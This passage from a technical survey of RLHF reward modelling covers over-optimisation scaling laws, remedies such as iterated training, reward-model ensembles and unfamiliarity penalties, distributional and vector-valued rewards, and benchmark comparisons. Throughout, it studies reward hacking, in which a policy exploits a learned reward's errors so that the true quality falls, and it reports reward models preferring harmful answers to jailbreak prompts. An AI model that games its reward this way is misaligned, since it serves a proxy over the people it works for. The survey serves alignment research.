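In both cases the gold score first rose and then fell, while the learned score kept rising. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas fitted the average gain in gold score:

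best-of-n: gain = d · (a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: gain = d · (a − b·log d)

The constants a and b depend on the method, the reward model's size and its training data. A larger a makes the initial rise steeper, and a larger b makes the fall start earlier. The table shows the best-of-n curve for the illustrative values a = 0.8 and b = 0.2.

| Responses sampled, n | KL divergence | d | Gain in gold score |
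|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.67 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 0.80 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.76 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.53 |

The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b), where d is the square root of the KL divergence. Sampling 60,000 responses takes about 400 times as much compute as sampling 147 and gives a worse result. The reinforcement learning curve peaks where log d = a/b − 1, so with a = 0.3 and b = 0.1 the peak is at a KL divergence of about 55. Reinforcement learning generally needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same change in score, so a KL limit that suits one method is little help in choosing a limit for the other.

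Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for n up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to 60,000. The formula describes averages over many prompts, and results for single prompts are much more erratic. For the question "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the best of 10 answers by learned score was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was about a tornado full of sharp debris. Its learned score was higher than the sponge's, 0.90 against 0.23, but its gold score was −0.34. With 30,000 samples, the winner was an answer about potholes damaging cars, and the gold model scored it 0.55, above the sponge. The gold model makes mistakes too, but the experiment treats its scores as the true reward.

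Gao and colleagues suggest that two kinds of error shape the curve. The first is random noise. Suppose the learned score is the true score plus independent noise, both are normally distributed, and the noise has a third of the true score's variance. When the learned score rises, the true score then rises by three quarters as much on average. Noise like this slows improvement but can't make the true score fall. A fall requires the second kind, errors that grow as the policy moves away from the training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the comparisons, a reward model may keep rewarding length after extra length stops helping.

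Larger reward models had a smaller b, so their gold scores fell later. More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. With 2,000, one reward model's loss on held-out pairs was 0.686, barely below the 0.693 of a model that gives every response the same score. Four passes over the same data lowered it to 0.684, while 8,000 different comparisons lowered it to 0.655. Policy size mattered less. The gold score of a policy with 6 billion parameters rose less than the smaller policy's because it started higher, but it peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

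Policies trained with and without the KL penalty had about the same gold score at any given KL divergence, so the penalty worked like stopping training early. The team warns that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

### Where the errors are, and how much data there is

Training without a separate reward model produces a similar curve. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement learning formula to DPO and related methods, using win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of a gold score. The formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. Correcting the objective for length did not remove overoptimization and may have made it worse.

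The true reward doesn't always rise before it falls. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) works through a case with so few possible outputs that every quantity can be calculated. It compares two learned rewards with the same largest error, 0.9. The first overrates poor outputs that the starting policy rarely writes. As the KL penalty weakens, the true reward rises from 0.31 to about 0.67 and then drops to 0.40. The second overrates an output that the starting policy already writes often, and the true reward falls from the beginning. A KL penalty offers little protection against the second kind of error, because the policy can exploit it while staying close to the starting policy.

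Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for how the curve depends on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive one from a simplified model. They treat the gold scores of all possible responses as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The best of m such draws is on average at most σ·√(2 log m) above the mean. A dataset of M comparisons contains at most 2M responses and reveals nothing about the others, so the number of comparisons limits the possible gain. The KL divergence K sets a separate limit of σ·√(2K). Together these give

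gain ≤ σ · √( 2 · min[ K, log(1 + 2pM) ] )

where p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The bound holds whether the judge always picks the better response or follows the Bradley-Terry model. It implies that the useful KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. To double it, developers would have to roughly square the size of their dataset.

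Tests of the rule used a gold model of 70 billion parameters and learned reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. Over that range of M, the number of comparisons, √(log M) increases by only 40%. For the smallest model and a noiseless judge, a straight line in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the best achievable gain, against 80% for √M and 57% for M. But log M explained 99.0%, so the evidence for slow growth is much stronger than the evidence for the exact formula. When the judge followed the Bradley-Terry model, about a third of its choices differed from those of the noiseless judge, and the fit was slightly looser, at 95% to 96%.

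The Bradley-Terry assumption was exactly true in those noisy runs, but the amount of data still limited the gain. Aouad and colleagues selected from, or reweighted, a fixed pool of 8,192 responses to each prompt rather than training a policy.

### Remedies and their gains

The remedy is to collect new comparisons as the policy changes. Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the benefit. If reinforcement learning covers the same total distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model each time and unchanged constants, the final gold score is b·d·log k higher than with one round. Going from one round to two adds 0.69·b·d, but going from three to four adds only 0.29·b·d.

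Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of RLHF with a policy of 410 million parameters and a gold model of 7 billion. After one round, the gold score turned negative once the KL divergence passed about 200. After four rounds, it stayed positive at that divergence, whether the reward model was trained on all the comparisons so far, a sample of them or only the newest. Training on all of them worked best. Most methods gained little after the third round, as the formula would suggest, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth.

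Results were best when every round restarted from the original policy, a step that Gao and colleagues' calculation doesn't assume. When training continued from the previous round's policy instead, the average gold score stayed at or below zero in the last two rounds, and a better reward model couldn't easily repair a policy that had already over-optimised.

Another approach is to train several reward models and penalise responses whose scores vary between them. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes two rules for combining the scores. Worst-case optimisation uses the lowest score, and uncertainty-weighted optimisation subtracts a multiple of the scores' variance from their average. Suppose three reward models give one response scores of 4, 4 and 1, and another response 2, 2 and 2. The first response has the higher average, 3 against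 2, but its lowest score is 1 and its variance is 2. If the variance is subtracted once, both rules give the first response 1 and the second 2, so both rank the second higher.

These rules fail when all the reward models make the same mistake. In Wolf and colleagues' experiments with 70-million-parameter models, averaging the reward models from successive rounds did not clearly improve on using the newest one. With 160 million parameters, both averaging and worst-case optimisation came close to the results of pooling all the data.

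Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, penalise unfamiliar responses directly. They train a second network to predict the reward model's internal state on typical responses from the policy. The network predicts poorly on unusual responses, so they subtract a multiple of its prediction error from the reward. They tested this with best-of-n sampling on problems with checkable answers, where the true reward was whether the answer was correct. The table gives accuracy with 512 samples.

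| Test | Reward model alone | Reward model with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 71.5% | 81.1% | 80.3% |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 8.5% | 10.1% | 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard (mixed reasoning) | 1.7% | 11.0% | 22.1% |

On GSM8K, the reward model alone reached 79.3% with fewer samples before its accuracy fell. The penalty prevented most of that fall. The last column shows that picking the most typical response, without a reward model, did almost as well on GSM8K and better on the other two tests. Much of the gain therefore came from avoiding strange answers, on tasks where this reward model was a poor guide. A penalty on unfamiliarity could do more harm where the best answers are unusual.

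Developers with some access to the true reward can use it for calibration. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) combines models to generate an answer, giving them the weights that do best on a small set of prompts with known gold scores. Reference answers can supply those scores for mathematics, but developers would have to collect reliable human judgements for open-ended requests.

### Why an accurate reward model can be a poor teacher

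Most benchmarks measure a reward model's accuracy, the share of pairs it puts in the right order. Accuracy doesn't depend on the size of the gap between the two scores in a pair. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that reinforcement learning depends heavily on those gaps.

Take the simplest possible policy, with one adjustable number for each response. Leaving aside the KL penalty, reinforcement learning changes the number for response y at a rate of

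π(y) · ( r(y) − average reward )

Suppose the policy writes two responses equally often. If their scores are 1 and 0, the rates are 0.25 and −0.25. If the scores are 0.51 and 0.49, the rates are fifty times smaller, although the order is the same. The speed of learning depends on the reward variance, which is the variance of the scores over the responses that the policy writes. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the reward by a given amount grows at least as fast as the inverse cube root of this variance, so if the variance is a thousand times smaller, the minimum time is ten times longer.

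Scaling up all the scores would increase their variance but also weaken the KL penalty, so the researchers put all their reward models on a common scale. They trained a 2.8-billion-parameter policy on each of seven rewards: five learned reward models, the gold reward, and a flattened gold reward that kept the responses in the right order but moved their scores closer together. The table shows five of the seven.

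| Reward used in training | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's own responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from the policy's responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Learned from half of each | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Learned from UltraFeedback responses | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Gold reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| Flattened gold reward | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

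Training on the flattened reward raised the gold score much more slowly than training on less accurate models did. For the first couple of passes over the data, a learned reward model worked better than the gold reward itself. With longer training the ranking could change, because the gold score levelled off sooner under the learned models and sometimes fell.

After one pass, the gain in gold score had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses. The second correlation is negative partly because the researchers designed one perfectly accurate reward to have low variance. The average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94. High variance isn't enough on its own. Razin and colleagues also tried four public reward models on several policies. The one with the highest variance raised its own score the most, but it was too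 inaccurate for the gold score to rise as much.

The flattened reward is perfect if we judge it only by how it orders responses. The Bradley-Terry loss also constrains the gaps between scores, because each gap should match the log-odds of the judges' choices. But if judges split almost evenly between the responses that a policy tends to write, the correct gaps are small and the policy will learn slowly from them. Pukdee and colleagues found that small gaps also make the scores themselves harder to learn. Best-of-n sampling avoids the slow policy learning because it uses only the order of the scores, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice for it.

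*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) found a similar mismatch with judges that produce no scores, which are language models that read two stories and name the better one. Some reason before answering and others answer immediately. At every size tested, the reasoning judges agreed more often with a gold model on a fixed set of stories. But when DPO used the judges' labels on newly written stories, the immediate judges' labels produced policies with higher peak gold ratings in seven of eight matched comparisons. With judges of 4 billion parameters, the policy trained on the reasoning judge's labels peaked at 803 and then fell to 501, while the policy trained on the immediate judge's labels peaked at 961.

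The two kinds of judge were also trained differently, so the reasoning itself may not be the cause. The gold model also answers immediately and may share tendencies with the judges that do the same. A limited follow-up by Raychev and colleagues with a different judge was inconclusive.

### Judges who apply different criteria

Researchers have to build disagreement between judges into an experiment of this kind. Siththaranjan and colleagues did so to test their result that hidden context makes the fitted scores follow the Borda ranking. In their simulation, each response is a number y between 0 and 1. Below 0.8, its utility is y. At 0.8 and above, its utility is 2y in half of all contexts and zero in the other half, so its average utility is still y.

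The Borda score is y + 0.1 for y < 0.8 and (y + 0.1)/2 for y ≥ 0.8. A response at y = 0.7 therefore has a Borda score of 0.8, while one at y = 0.9 has a score of 0.5, despite its higher average utility. The fitted scores closely followed the Borda scores and departed from average utility where the theory predicts.

Dong and colleagues assume that each judge follows the Bradley-Terry model with their own utilities. They compare a reward model's loss with that of an ideal predictor that knows every pooled preference probability, and they split the difference into two parts. The first arises when the representation is too coarse to tell some responses apart. The second arises when no single score can fit the pooled preferences, and it grows as a finer representation exposes more conflicts. In simulations and in real data on jokes, sushi and chatbot answers, the total difference was often lowest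 at an intermediate level of detail. The rise beyond that level probably reflects limited data or imperfect fitting, since a model could in principle ignore the extra detail.

A second experiment by Siththaranjan and colleagues used human judgements from Anthropic's dataset. People had chosen the more helpful response in half of the pairs and the more harmless one in the other half. A reward model trained on both halves does not receive the criterion used for each pair, so the criterion is hidden context. The researchers tested this model on jailbreak prompts, which are designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help. Each prompt came with one safe response and one harmful one.

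The reward model trained on the pooled helpfulness and harmlessness data preferred the harmful response for 25.1% of the prompts. A model trained only on the harmlessness data did so for 3.7%, and one trained only on the helpfulness data for 52.4%. However, the harmlessness model was no better than chance at recognising helpful answers, so dropping the helpfulness data is not a solution.

Their alternative, distributional preference learning, gives each response a distribution of scores instead of one number. In one version this is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the network outputs both. The loss for a comparison is

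loss = − log Φ( (μ_c − μ_r) / √(σ_c² + σ_r²) )

where c marks the chosen response, r the rejected one, and Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t. The expression inside the logarithm is the probability that a random draw from the chosen response's distribution exceeds a draw from the rejected one's. This is Thurstone's model with a separate spread for each response. If the means differ by 1 and both standard deviations are 0.5, the predicted preference is 92%. If one of them is 2 instead, it drops to 69%. The network can therefore fit inconsistent choices about a response by widening its distribution.

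The other version assigns a probability to each of several fixed score levels. Its loss is the negative log of the probability that the level drawn for the chosen response is higher than the level drawn for the rejected one, counting half the probability of a tie. Both versions draw the two scores independently, although one judge assesses both responses by the same criterion.

A developer then needs a rule for turning each distribution into a reward. The risk-averse rule uses the score that a response has only a 1% chance of falling below, which for a normal distribution is μ − 2.33σ. Suppose a safe refusal has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, while a harmful but helpful answer has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 2 because the two criteria conflict. The harmful answer has the higher mean but the lower risk-averse score, −2.7 compared with −0.2 for the refusal.

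| Reward model | Trained on | Prefers the harmful response | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Normal distribution, mean score | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Normal distribution, risk-averse score | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Score levels, mean score | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
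| Score levels, risk-averse score | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The best result, 13.4%, is about half the standard model's rate, but helpfulness accuracy fell by two percentage points. The improvement comes from the risk-averse rule, since without it both distributional models did worse than the standard one. The researchers scored fixed pairs of responses rather than training a chatbot, so they didn't test whether a policy trained on the risk-averse score would learn new ways to exploit it. When developers know which criterion each judge applied, they can train separate reward models for helpfulness and safety, as Meta did for Llama 2. The distributional method is more useful when nobody recorded the criterion.

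*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) also proposes replacing the single score with a distribution, but one that represents the reward model's uncertainty, in order to limit over-optimisation. More data should narrow that distribution, whereas the spread in distributional preference learning comes from conflicting judgements and would remain with unlimited data.

That spread can also reveal hidden context. The researchers calculated the share of variation in scores that comes from differences between the responses' means. With normal distributions, this share was 0.89 for the helpfulness data and 0.77 for the harmlessness data, but only 0.53 for the two combined. A low share suggests that something is missing from the reward model's input, but it doesn't identify what, and careless judges would lower the share too.

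## Head-to-head comparisons of training objectives

Few studies compare training objectives using the same data and base model, partly because different objectives often need different kinds of judgement.

### Ratings and comparisons of the same responses

The main alternative to training on comparisons is regression on ratings. People rate each response separately, and the network learns to predict the rating by minimising the squared error. Public datasets used to contain either ratings or comparisons collected for training reward models, but not both. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) collected both for the same responses in *HelpSteer2-Preference*.

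Annotators rated two responses to each prompt on five-point scales for helpfulness and four other qualities, then marked one as slightly better, better or much better. Three to five people judged most pairs, and the team averaged the three most similar judgements. It dropped the 10% of pairs on which these three differed widely, and the 22% on which the average rounded to zero, meaning no preference. This left 7,118 pairs and raised a standard measure of agreement, on which 1 is perfect, from 0.49 to 0.88. The experiment therefore covers pairs on which judges largely agree, where a single score is most likely to work.

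The comparisons contained information that the ratings missed. Among pairs with equal helpfulness ratings, annotators still consistently preferred one response 45.5% of the time.

Wang and colleagues trained every reward model from the same 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model. They measured the models' accuracy, averaged over four categories, on *RewardBench* (2024), which has 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse response. They tried the ordinary loss, the loss with a margin, and a scaled loss that gives stronger preferences more weight.

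| Objective | Started from the language model | Started from the helpfulness regression model |
|---|---|---|
| Regression on helpfulness | 93.0% | |
| Regression on all five qualities | 92.4% | |
| Bradley-Terry | 91.5% | 92.7% |
| Bradley-Terry with margin | 91.5% | 93.0% |
| Scaled Bradley-Terry | 92.7% | 93.7% |

With about 3,000 test pairs, the sampling error in one model's accuracy is at least half a percentage point, so the best regression model and the scaled loss are effectively tied. Both use information about how much better one response is than the other, which the ordinary loss ignores. The margin loss also uses this information, but it did not improve accuracy when training started from the language model. The researchers tuned the learning rate separately for each objective, which could account for some of the small differences. Training on ratings and then on comparisons worked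 best.

The two methods also produce different kinds of score. The regression model's scores mostly stay between 0 and 4, where 4 means "perfectly helpful", so a developer can discard responses below a chosen cut-off. The best Bradley-Terry model gave RewardBench responses scores from −33.5 to 2.7, a scale with no natural cut-off.

### A reward that only has to rank

Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, argue that a reward model doesn't need to predict how often people choose each response. It only needs order consistency, which means that the learned reward r̂ puts any two responses in the same order as the true reward r:

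( r̂(x₁, y₁) − r̂(x₂, y₂) ) × ( r(x₁, y₁) − r(x₂, y₂) ) > 0

If the true rewards are 1, 2 and 3, learned rewards of 1, 10 and 11 are good enough for best-of-n sampling because they preserve the order. In reinforcement learning, the size of the gaps matters too.

Their alternative is an ordinary classifier. It splits each comparison into two separate examples, a chosen response labelled as a win and a rejected response labelled as a loss. The classifier reads one response at a time and predicts whether it won, and the log-odds of its prediction serve as the score s. The loss for one comparison is

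loss = − log sigmoid(s_c) − log sigmoid(−s_r)

where c marks the chosen response and r the rejected one. If their scores are 3 and 1, the Bradley-Terry loss is only 0.13, because the order is right by two points. The classifier's loss is 1.36, almost all of it for giving a positive score to a response that lost.

With unlimited data and a score that can be set independently for each response, the classifier's optimal score is the log-odds of the response's average win rate. It therefore ranks responses by their Borda scores, as the Bradley-Terry loss does under the conditions described earlier. Any advantage over Bradley-Terry has to come from how well the classifier learns from limited data.

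Sun and colleagues prove that a model will usually order responses correctly if it matches the recorded choices often enough. But the theorem guarantees the right order on 90% of pairs only if the model matches more than 99.9% of the choices. Human annotators agree far less often than that, so the argument for the classifier depends on the experiments.

The experiments covered more than 12,000 training runs, using responses from six language models to prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness datasets. A gold model supplied the judgements. The reward models were small networks, or sets of decision trees, that read a fixed numerical summary of each text. The measure of each reward model was the gain in gold score from using it to pick the best of 500 responses.

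The classifiers generally did better. In one set of runs, the researchers varied the share of wrong labels from 5% to 38%. The classifiers' performance fell less as the errors increased, but the Bradley-Terry loss did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong. In another set, with 5,000 to 40,000 comparisons, the classifiers did better at every size.

In these runs, the simulated judge picked the better response with probability sigmoid(β × gap in gold score), so the Bradley-Terry model was exactly true and the classifiers couldn't have described the choices more accurately. They must have done better because they were easier to fit to noisy data, at least with small networks and best-of-n sampling.

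In the same experiments, training on comparisons between responses to different prompts improved the reward models substantially. Responses to one prompt are often similar in quality, and a judge makes more mistakes on close pairs. In a simplified case where the true rewards follow a normal distribution, the judge is right 67% of the time when β times the standard deviation is 1, and 78% when it is 2. Mixing prompts widens the spread of rewards. A gold model can score any two responses, but a person may have no sensible way to decide whether a recipe is better than an answer about tax law, so the benefit may not carry over to human judges.

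### Giving each response a vector

A classifier still gives each response one score. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, replace the score with a vector, or list of numbers. In the simplest version each response has two numbers, a and b, and

log-odds that response 1 beats response 2 = a₁·b₂ − b₁·a₂

Swapping the responses flips the sign, so the two probabilities always add up to 1. If b is 1 for every response, the formula becomes a₁ − a₂, which is the Bradley-Terry model. If b can vary, the model can represent cycles. These vectors reproduce softened rock-paper-scissors:

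| Response | a | b |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.895 | 0 |
| B | −0.447 | 0.775 |
| C | −0.447 | −0.775 |

The log-odds that A beats B are 0.895 × 0.775 − 0 × (−0.447) = 0.69, which gives a probability of 2/3. The same calculation gives 2/3 for B over C and for C over A. The three vectors point a third of a turn apart, and each response beats the next one round the circle.

Longer vectors can represent any set of log-odds. The network still processes each response only once, and simple arithmetic on the vectors then gives the log-odds for every pair. A network that processes two responses together can also represent cycles, but it needs a separate pass for each pair, and its output may change with the order of the responses.

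Zhang and colleagues tested the vector model on cycles built from UltraFeedback, which rates responses on instruction following, honesty, truthfulness and helpfulness. They found sets of three responses where A beat B on one criterion, B beat C on another and C beat A on a third, and labelled each pair by its own criterion. On four such datasets, the vector model got every pair right, while the Bradley-Terry model got between 50% and 63%. A single score could not have matched the vector model, because no ranking can get more than two thirds of the pairs in a three-way cycle right. The result confirms that vectors can fit cycles, but it doesn't show that people's choices contain many.

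The original paper also reported a large gain on RewardBench for a small base model. In *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained both kinds of model again on a version of the same 80,000-pair dataset and tested them on a harder benchmark, *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025). It has 1,865 prompts, most of them written by real users and not previously released. For most prompts, the reward model has to pick the one correct response out of four, so random guessing gives 25% accuracy.

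The table shows the best result for each method. Huang and colleagues propose the hybrid, which adds an ordinary score difference to the vector formula.

| Study and benchmark | Base model | Bradley-Terry | Vector | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, RewardBench | Gemma 2B | 74.9% | 82.3% | |
| Zhang and colleagues, RewardBench | Llama 3.1 8B | 90.6% | 91.9% | |
| Huang and colleagues, RewardBench | Gemma 2B | 79.8% | 81.0% | 82.2% |
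| Huang and colleagues, RewardBench | Llama 3.1 8B | 90.5% | 91.1% | 92.0% |
| Huang and colleagues, RewardBench 2 | Gemma 2B | 55.9% | 56.4% | 57.6% |
| Huang and colleagues, RewardBench 2 | Llama 3.1 8B | 70.1% | 70.1% | 71.0% |

Most of the original gain for Gemma disappeared because the retrained Bradley-Terry model was five points better. On RewardBench 2, the vector model and the single-score model perform about equally well.

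When the vector model gives each response two numbers, no response can beat every member of a cycle, because the members must point in directions all round the circle and a response can beat only those within half a turn on one side of it. The hybrid adds a score, and a response with a high enough score can beat them all. In tests on constructed data with a cycle and one response that beats all its members, the hybrid learned faster than the vector model and was more accurate at the end.

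The hybrid's lead on real data is small. For the Llama models, sampling error in one model's RewardBench 2 average is about 1.2 points, although testing every model on the same prompts makes the comparison somewhat more precise. Huang and colleagues highlight the hybrid's advantage on questions with several correct answers, where it scored 74.5% against 73.5%, a difference of one question out of 102. Removing one of the hybrid's components raised the average in some versions.

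RewardBench and RewardBench 2 do not test whether a model can represent cyclic preferences. RewardBench has one better and one worse response per prompt, and RewardBench 2 checks whether correct responses beat incorrect ones, so a model that gives each response a single score could get everything right on both. If vectors improve results on these benchmarks, they must do so by making the network easier to train or better at generalising. So far, their added freedom has made a decisive difference only on data constructed to contain cycles.

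### Giving each response a distribution of ratings

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) replaces the score with probabilities for the ratings 1 to 9. The language model reads a prompt and a response, and the method takes the probabilities that the model gives to the digits 1 to 9 as its next token and scales them to add up to 1. If p_c and p_r are the resulting distributions for the chosen and rejected responses, then

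P(chosen beats rejected) = sum over s of p_c(s) · [ p_r(1) + … + p_r(s − 1) ]

The loss is the negative log of this probability. The approach closely resembles the version of distributional preference learning that uses fixed score levels, except that it counts ties as failures rather than half-wins.

A distribution with two peaks can describe a response that some judges love and others hate. Distributions can even represent cycles. In this example, each response has three equally likely ratings:

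| Response | Possible ratings | Average |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 4, 9 | 5 |
| B | 1, 6, 8 | 5 |
| C | 3, 5, 7 | 5 |

A gets a higher rating than B in five of the nine possible combinations, B gets a higher rating than C in five, and C gets a higher rating than A in five. But the method uses the average rating as the reward, so a policy would receive the same reward for all three. Neither the cycle nor the disagreement would affect best-of-n sampling or policy training.

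The models trained on 130,000 comparisons from public datasets. When the researchers trained the same 32-billion-parameter base model with the Bradley-Terry loss, accuracy was 1.1 to 2.1 points lower across their benchmarks. In a separate test on role-playing conversations with a 7-billion-parameter base model, the ordinal model averaged 64.3% over four measures, against 63.5% for the ordinary loss and 64.2% for the loss with a margin. With general data added, the figures were 68.1%, 66.3% and 67.9%. Adding a margin therefore achieved nearly all of the gain in that test. Labels marking responses as good, normal or bad raised the ordinal model's averages further, to 65.4% and 70.2%, but they also gave it more information.

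The ordinal ratings are meant to be better calibrated, so that when a model is 80% confident, it is right about 80% of the time. The average gap between confidence and accuracy on RewardBench was 10.6 percentage points, or 5.2 with the quality labels, compared with 26.7 for the base language model. The base model isn't a Bradley-Terry reward model, so these figures don't show which training objective gives better calibration. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026) converts the scores of existing reward models into probabilities and finds that the better-calibrated models on RewardBench 2 also tend to be more accurate.

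*Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) tested what happens when the score is optimised. It trained several reward models on the same 40,000 comparisons and used each to pick the best of up to 405 responses. The Bradley-Terry model's own scores rose the most, but a gold model rated its picks lowest and those of a Bayesian variant highest. This is evidence that a different objective can reduce over-optimisation, although the gold model's ratings only approximate human preferences.

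### Separate reward models and DPO

A policy trained with DPO implies a reward for each response, which can be tested on unseen pairs by checking whether the better response gets the higher reward. RewardBench used this test to rank implicit rewards alongside ordinary reward models. But the models it ranked also differ in base model and training data, so their ranks can't isolate the effect of the objective.

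Wang and colleagues made a closer comparison, but of policies rather than rewards. They trained the same 70-billion-parameter model either with DPO on their comparisons or with one of two reinforcement learning algorithms, PPO or REINFORCE, using their best reward model. PPO trains an extra network to predict the expected reward, while their version of REINFORCE compares each response's reward with the average reward of three other responses to the same prompt. The table shows results on three benchmarks, all judged by GPT-4 Turbo.

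| Training | Arena Hard | AlpacaEval 2.0, corrected for length | MT Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.7 | 38.1 | 8.22 |
| DPO | 52.8 | 40.4 | 8.66 |
| DPO with scaled loss | 52.9 | 41.0 | 8.74 |
| PPO | 58.6 | 43.8 | 8.74 |
| REINFORCE | 85.0 | 57.6 | 8.98 |

Reinforcement learning did at least as well as DPO on every benchmark, and REINFORCE did much better. But the methods differed in more than the reward. Reinforcement learning used newly written responses, while DPO used the fixed pairs in the dataset. The reward model had also learned from the ratings, which DPO didn't use. And although REINFORCE and PPO used the same reward model, the gap between them is far larger than the gap between PPO and DPO.

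The result may not hold everywhere, since Malik and colleagues note that developers often report better results from simpler direct methods. A separate reward model is still more practical for best-of-n sampling because it can score a response from any policy in a single pass, while DPO's implicit reward requires both the trained policy and its starting model.

### Judges that write out their reasons

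Because their annotators had written a justification for each preference, Wang and colleagues could also train generative judges, which write a verdict instead of computing a score, on matched data. A judge trained only to name the better response reached 90.0% on RewardBench, compared with 92.7% for a model trained with the scaled Bradley-Terry loss. Training the judge to write a justification first lowered its score to 88.1%. The training set had only 6,766 pairs, and its free-form justifications may be a poor guide to reasoning about mathematics or safety, so larger or more structured datasets could give a different result.

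*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* reproduces more mixed results from the company DeepSeek, which compared a Bradley-Terry model with a judge that writes critiques. Both models have 27 billion parameters. The two PPE benchmarks test agreement with human preferences and recognition of correct answers, and RMB covers a range of skills.

| Benchmark | Bradley-Terry | Generative judge |
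|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 81.7% | 86.9% |
| PPE, human preferences | 68.3% | 64.7% |
| PPE, correctness | 66.7% | 59.8% |
| RMB | 57.9% | 69.0% |

Which type of reward model looks better depends on the benchmark. One reason may be that some benchmarks use labels from language models. Wang and colleagues compared their best model with a competitor on RewardBench's difficult chat questions. The two scored within about two points of each other on subsets with human labels. On subsets labelled by GPT-4, their model was 11 to 19 points behind, probably because the competitor's training data included GPT-4's judgements.

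In mid-2025, a scalar reward model with only 8 billion parameters had the highest average score on RewardBench 2, 84.1%. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, acting as a judge, scored 79.5%. Gemini did better at mathematics, with 90% against 78%, but the scalar model was better at spotting answers that missed the point of the question, with 98% against 81%. Much stronger general models have appeared since, so the two types may compare differently today.

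Later tests aren't always comparable with the original table. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), which gives judges written guidance on how to evaluate answers, leaves out the questions with several correct answers because its judges have to pick one response. Those questions test whether correct answers get similar scores, all well above those of wrong answers, which a single pick can't show. For the prompt "Name a color of the rainbow", for example, "red" and "green" should score about the same.

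Computation also matters when a training run needs millions of scores. Wang and colleagues estimate that scoring a response with a scalar model takes about as much computation as generating one token, while a written judgement can take hundreds of tokens.

### How far benchmark accuracy predicts the policy

Developers use these benchmarks to choose reward models for training, so accuracy is useful to them only if it predicts the quality of the resulting policy. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that among the top reward models, higher RewardBench scores correlated with worse results after RLHF.

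RewardBench 2 was designed to predict downstream performance better. Malik and colleagues report that its scores correlate strongly with the results of best-of-n sampling, but describe the benchmark only as a helpful signal for PPO. Even a high-scoring reward model could lead to much worse training if it was built from a different model family than the policy, so they advise against simply choosing the highest-scoring model.

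Huang and colleagues also used six of their reward models to train the same 8-billion-parameter Llama policy with the same algorithm. In each of three rounds, the policy generated five responses to each prompt, and training favoured those that the reward model predicted would beat the others. The table shows the policies after the third round.

| Reward model | Base model | RewardBench 2 | AlpacaEval 2.0, corrected for length | Arena-Hard |
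|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | Gemma 2B | 55.9% | 40.1% | 40.9% |
| Bradley-Terry | Llama 3.1 8B | 70.1% | 40.6% | 43.7% |
| Vector | Gemma 2B | 56.4% | 40.3% | 42.1% |
| Vector | Llama 3.1 8B | 69.7% | 41.1% | 41.2% |
| Hybrid | Gemma 2B | 57.1% | 43.0% | 43.6% |
| Hybrid | Llama 3.1 8B | 70.7% | 40.6% | 44.6% |

The Llama reward models were 13 to 14 points more accurate and came from the same family as the policy, but the policies trained with them were only slightly better on average. The training algorithm uses win probabilities, which limit the effect of very large score gaps, so the result may not apply to ordinary RLHF.

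Answer length can also distort such comparisons. After the final round in Zhang and colleagues' experiments, policies trained with the vector model had higher raw win rates on AlpacaEval than those trained with the Bradley-Terry model, but they also wrote longer answers. After correction for length, the Bradley-Terry policies were ahead in all four settings, by 1.4 to 4.5 points.

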